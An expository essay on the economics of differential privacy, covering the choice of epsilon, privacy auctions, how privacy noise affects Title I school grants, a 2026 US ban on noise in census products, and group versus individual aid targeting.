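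A more serious problem is that the planner compares privacy loss in dollars with misallocation in squared dollars. At ε = 2.52, the assumed privacy loss is about $3,500 per child, while the misallocation is 70 cents per student. The two balance only because of the squaring, which also makes the meaning of "equal weight" depend on the currency unit. The same calculation gives an ε of 0.25 in thousands of dollars and 11.7 in cents.

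Abowd and Schmutte call the example stylized and say that there is virtually no evidence on the social value of public statistics. They also want better measurements of the price people put on the kind of inference that published statistics allow. Until those exist, an agency can use their condition to identify what it needs to know, but the example does not justify choosing 2.52.

Some improvements don't require anyone to put a value on privacy. The Census Bureau protects its detailed tables on businesses before publishing them, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the same tables to calculate the national accounts. Abowd and Schmutte argue that accuracy and privacy would both improve if the Bureau of Economic Analysis used the confidential figures instead and protected only the final accounts.

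### Buying privacy at auction

A market could reveal v through the payments people accept. *Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2011) studies an analyst who wants to know how many of a hospital's n patients have some condition. The hospital already knows who has it, so patients can't lie about their health, but they can lie about their price. A patient with price v loses v × ε when the analyst uses her data with privacy parameter ε, and she must receive at least that much.

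An accurate estimate requires enough sellers, each accepting enough privacy loss. Suppose the sellers are 1,000 patients and the analyst wants to be within 25 of the true count at least two thirds of the time. Ghosh and Roth's main theorem implies that at least 900 patients must each accept an ε of at least 0.01. Random sampling doesn't avoid this, because everyone who might be in the sample bears some privacy loss.

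Their auction sets both quantities together. It buys from the m patients with the lowest prices and assumes that half of the other n − m have the condition. That guess can be wrong by up to (n − m)/2, so there is little point in paying for noise much smaller than this. The auction therefore adds Laplace noise of scale n − m, which means that ε = 1/(n − m). Given a budget B, it chooses the largest m for which the last seller's loss is no more than an equal share of the budget:

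v_m / (n − m) ≤ B/m.

Every seller receives the same payment, the smaller of B/m and the loss of the first patient left out. As in a second-price auction, nobody gains by misstating her price.

Suppose the 1,000 patients' prices are $1, $2 and so on up to $1,000 per unit of ε.

| Budget | Sellers | ε | Payment to each | Standard deviation of the noise | Largest error from the missing patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
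| $1,000 | 618 | 0.0026 | $1.62 | 540 | 191 |
| $10,000 | 916 | 0.012 | $10.92 | 119 | 42 |
| $100,000 | 990 | 0.1 | $99.10 | 14 | 5 |

With a budget of $1,000, the estimate is too noisy to use. A larger budget brings in more sellers and pays each of them to give up more privacy. Ghosh and Roth prove that, within the same budget, no truthful auction of this kind can be more accurate if it pays all sellers the same price.

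The analyst in this market pays only for what the estimate is worth to her. Abowd and Schmutte object that official statistics benefit many people outside any such transaction. Taking part in a census is also compulsory, so nobody can hold out for a better price.

### When the price gives the secret away

The auction pays patients for the use of their health data but not for the use of the prices they ask. Ghosh and Roth give the example of Alice, who visits an oncologist and then starts asking much more for her privacy. Anyone who learns her new price can guess that her health is the reason for the increase.

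They prove that if prices have no upper limit and are themselves private, no mechanism that asks people for their prices and compensates them fully can do better than guessing that half the patients have the condition. A mechanism can distinguish a hospital where nobody is ill from one where everybody is only if the patients' ε's add up to at least ln(4/3), or about 0.29, whatever their prices. The total bill must then be at least ln(4/3) times the lowest price, which is about $288,000 if every patient asks for at least $1 million. But the analyst sees the bill, so the bill has to satisfy differential privacy too. This means that a bill that is impossible under one list of prices must be impossible under every other list, so the analyst would have to pay at least $288,000 even if every patient asked for $1. The same argument works for any lowest price, however high, so no finite bill is large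 enough.

The theorem doesn't apply if prices are capped, but patients who want more than the cap won't take part. If those patients are mostly ill, the estimate is biased in a way the analyst can't measure.

Fleischer and Lyu (2012), in *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data*, offer everyone a contract instead of asking for prices. The contract pays ill and healthy patients different amounts, chosen so that both groups are equally likely to accept. Suppose healthy patients' prices are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and ill patients' from $0 to $1,000. At ε = 0.1, 90% of each group would accept a contract that pays $9 to the healthy and $90 to the ill, so accepting it reveals nothing about a patient's health. The analyst counts the ill patients who accept, adds noise and divides by 0.9.

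This works only if the analyst knows how prices are distributed in each group. If ill patients' prices actually go as high as $1,500, only 60% of them accept. The estimate is then a third too low, and accepting becomes evidence of good health. The payments would also reveal who is ill, so Fleischer and Lyu add noise to them. In this example the noise has a standard deviation of about $1,100, far more than the payments.

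Another solution, by Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth, requires no knowledge of the distributions. As Nissim and Xiao describe it, a surveyor makes the same take-it-or-leave-it offer to a random sample of people. If too few accept, she makes a higher offer to a new sample, repeating this until nearly everyone accepts. People who refuse reveal that their price is high but aren't paid for it, so the scheme does not satisfy the participation constraint.

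Nissim, Vadhan and Xiao (2014), in *Redrawing the Boundaries on Purchasing Data from Privacy-Sensitive Individuals*, extend the impossibility result to approximate differential privacy, but find an exception when everyone knows which answer is the more sensitive. Suppose being ill never lowers the price a patient asks for her data. The analyst offers everyone the same payment and counts only the ill patients whose price is below a cut-off. A healthy patient above the cut-off isn't counted, and wouldn't be if she were ill, because her price would be at least as high. An ill patient above the cut-off isn't counted either, and wouldn't be if she were healthy, because the count includes only ill patients. The count therefore reveals nothing about patients above the cut-off, and the analyst doesn't have to compensate them. Its error is roughly 1/ε plus the number of ill patients above the cut-off,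 so the method fails if many ill patients ask for a lot.

Later work also lets ε differ between people. *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (Fallah and Makhdoumi, 2022) chooses the estimator and the payments together when users' privacy costs differ, under both central and local privacy. It still assumes that the platform can verify the data.

### Privacy noise and ordinary error in school funding

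Abowd and Schmutte's example assumes that the Census Bureau knows exactly how many poor children live in each district, but it has only estimates. In *Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy*, Steed, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how much difference privacy noise makes when the data already contain errors. They treated the published estimates as the truth, simulated errors around them and recalculated each district's Title I grant. They then added privacy noise and compared the results.

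Ordinary data error alone cost districts about $1.06 billion in grants they should have received. Privacy noise at ε = 0.1 increased that loss by 4.65%, or about $49 million.

The increase is small because independent errors partly cancel. At ε = 0.1, Laplace noise on a district's count has a standard deviation of 14 children. If the estimate already has a standard deviation of 100, adding the noise raises it only to 101. But in a small district where the estimate's standard deviation is 14, the noise raises it to 20, an increase of about 40%.

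In a *Technical Comment* on the study, Cui, Gong and colleagues criticised how it estimated the losses from data error. Using their own estimator, they put those losses at $2.385 billion and found that privacy noise adds another 1.84%, or about $44 million. The two methods give very different estimates of the loss from data error but nearly the same estimate of the loss from privacy noise. In their *Response to comment* (2023), Steed and colleagues called the new method a valuable improvement.

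Cut-offs in the funding formula can turn a small error in the count into a large error in the grant. Some Title I grants go only to districts where more than 5% of children are eligible. Suppose a district has 1,000 children, 60 of them eligible, and receives $1,000 for each eligible child. If an error lowers the count by ten, the district loses its whole $60,000 grant rather than $10,000. Privacy noise at ε = 0.1 makes the district lose its grant 18% of the time. Without privacy noise, estimation error with a standard deviation of 20 children does so 31% of the time. Districts just below the cut-off can gain a whole grant in the same way. Phasing the grant in would reduce the damage from both kinds of error. Steed and colleagues found that reforms to the formula can also reduce the unequal effects of both on disadvantaged groups.

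In practice, few districts are close enough to a cut-off for the noise to change their eligibility. Slides published by the National Academies compare noised census tables with ordinary ones. For the grants with the 5% rule, which make up half of Title I, about 0.4% of districts lost eligibility because of the noise and about 0.4% gained it.

Nanayakkara and Hullman (2025) advise policymakers to simulate several noise levels before adopting differential privacy. The simulations show how much each ε would degrade the results in a particular use, though not how much privacy is worth.

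### The American ban on noise

The Census Bureau used differentially private noise after the 2020 census (Census Bureau, *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, 2026), but it can no longer choose an ε for its publications. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibited noise in all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which includes rounding, grouping and ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

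The order gives no reason for the change. According to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026), officials have said publicly that noise erodes trust in statistics because the methods are hard to explain, and that the balance between accuracy, confidentiality and detail is a policy choice.

Desfontaines objects in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the agencies still have a legal duty to keep people's data confidential, so the trade-off remains. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that Bureau officials conceded in August that the rule will prevent them from publishing some data. The order has also delayed the American Community Survey indefinitely, according to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"*.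 The Census Bureau says on a web page about business data that it is still evaluating ways to comply.

Coarsening can be as inaccurate as adding noise. Rounding a district's count to the nearest 50 produces errors with a standard deviation of about 14 children, the same as Laplace noise at ε = 0.1. With rounding, though, no count is off by more than 25, and that limit is easy to explain. But because rounding uses no randomness, it doesn't satisfy differential privacy at any finite ε.

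### Should aid go to people or to neighbourhoods?

An administrator can also reduce the need for personal data by giving aid to whole groups. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) compares this with choosing individuals when both methods must protect privacy. In its model, aid raises everyone's welfare by the same fixed amount up to a maximum, so aid to people who are already well off is partly or wholly wasted. Group targeting gives aid to everyone in the worst-off groups. Individual targeting finds the worst-off people wherever they live, but the administrator may have to pay for the data.

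Suppose a city has 10,000 residents in 100 neighbourhoods of equal size, and about 3,600 residents are in need. Aid costs $100 per person, and interviewing everyone to find out who needs it costs $50,000. In the ten worst neighbourhoods 80% of people are in need, and in the 40 worst the average is 60%.

| Budget | People in need reached by aiding neighbourhoods | People in need reached by interviewing and choosing individuals |
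|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 800 | 500 |
| $400,000 | 2,400 | 3,500 |

With the small budget, the interviews use up half the money. With the large one, they take a relatively small share, and aid to neighbourhoods increasingly goes to people who don't need it. Jacobsen and Kohli find that individual targeting generally does better when budgets are large, data are cheap, average welfare is high and individual need is easy to predict. It also does better when neighbourhoods differ little, because an address then reveals little about need.

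Jacobsen and Kohli also find that the level of privacy has little effect on which method is better. To choose individuals privately, the administrator publishes a noisy welfare cut-off, and everyone below it receives aid. She sets the cut-off a little low to avoid overspending. They use a different privacy parameter, ψ, and any mechanism with privacy parameter ε meets their condition at ψ = ε²/2. With ψ set to that value, 100 welfare brackets and a 97.5% chance of staying within budget, their formula implies a safety margin of about 15 places for ε = 1 and about 150 for ε = 0.1. Neither margin is large enough to change which method does better in the table.

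Group targeting requires adding noise only to each neighbourhood's rate of need. At ε = 0.1, that noise has a standard deviation of about 14 people in a neighbourhood of 100, so the administrator may misrank similar neighbourhoods but will rarely confuse a very poor one with a rich one.

However, the two methods give different protection. Individual targeting can satisfy only joint differential privacy, so the aid a person receives can still expose her. Jacobsen and Kohli point out that receiving an anti-poverty benefit reveals that someone is poor and can lead to shame or to jealousy among peers. If everyone in a neighbourhood receives the benefit, it reveals only where they live.
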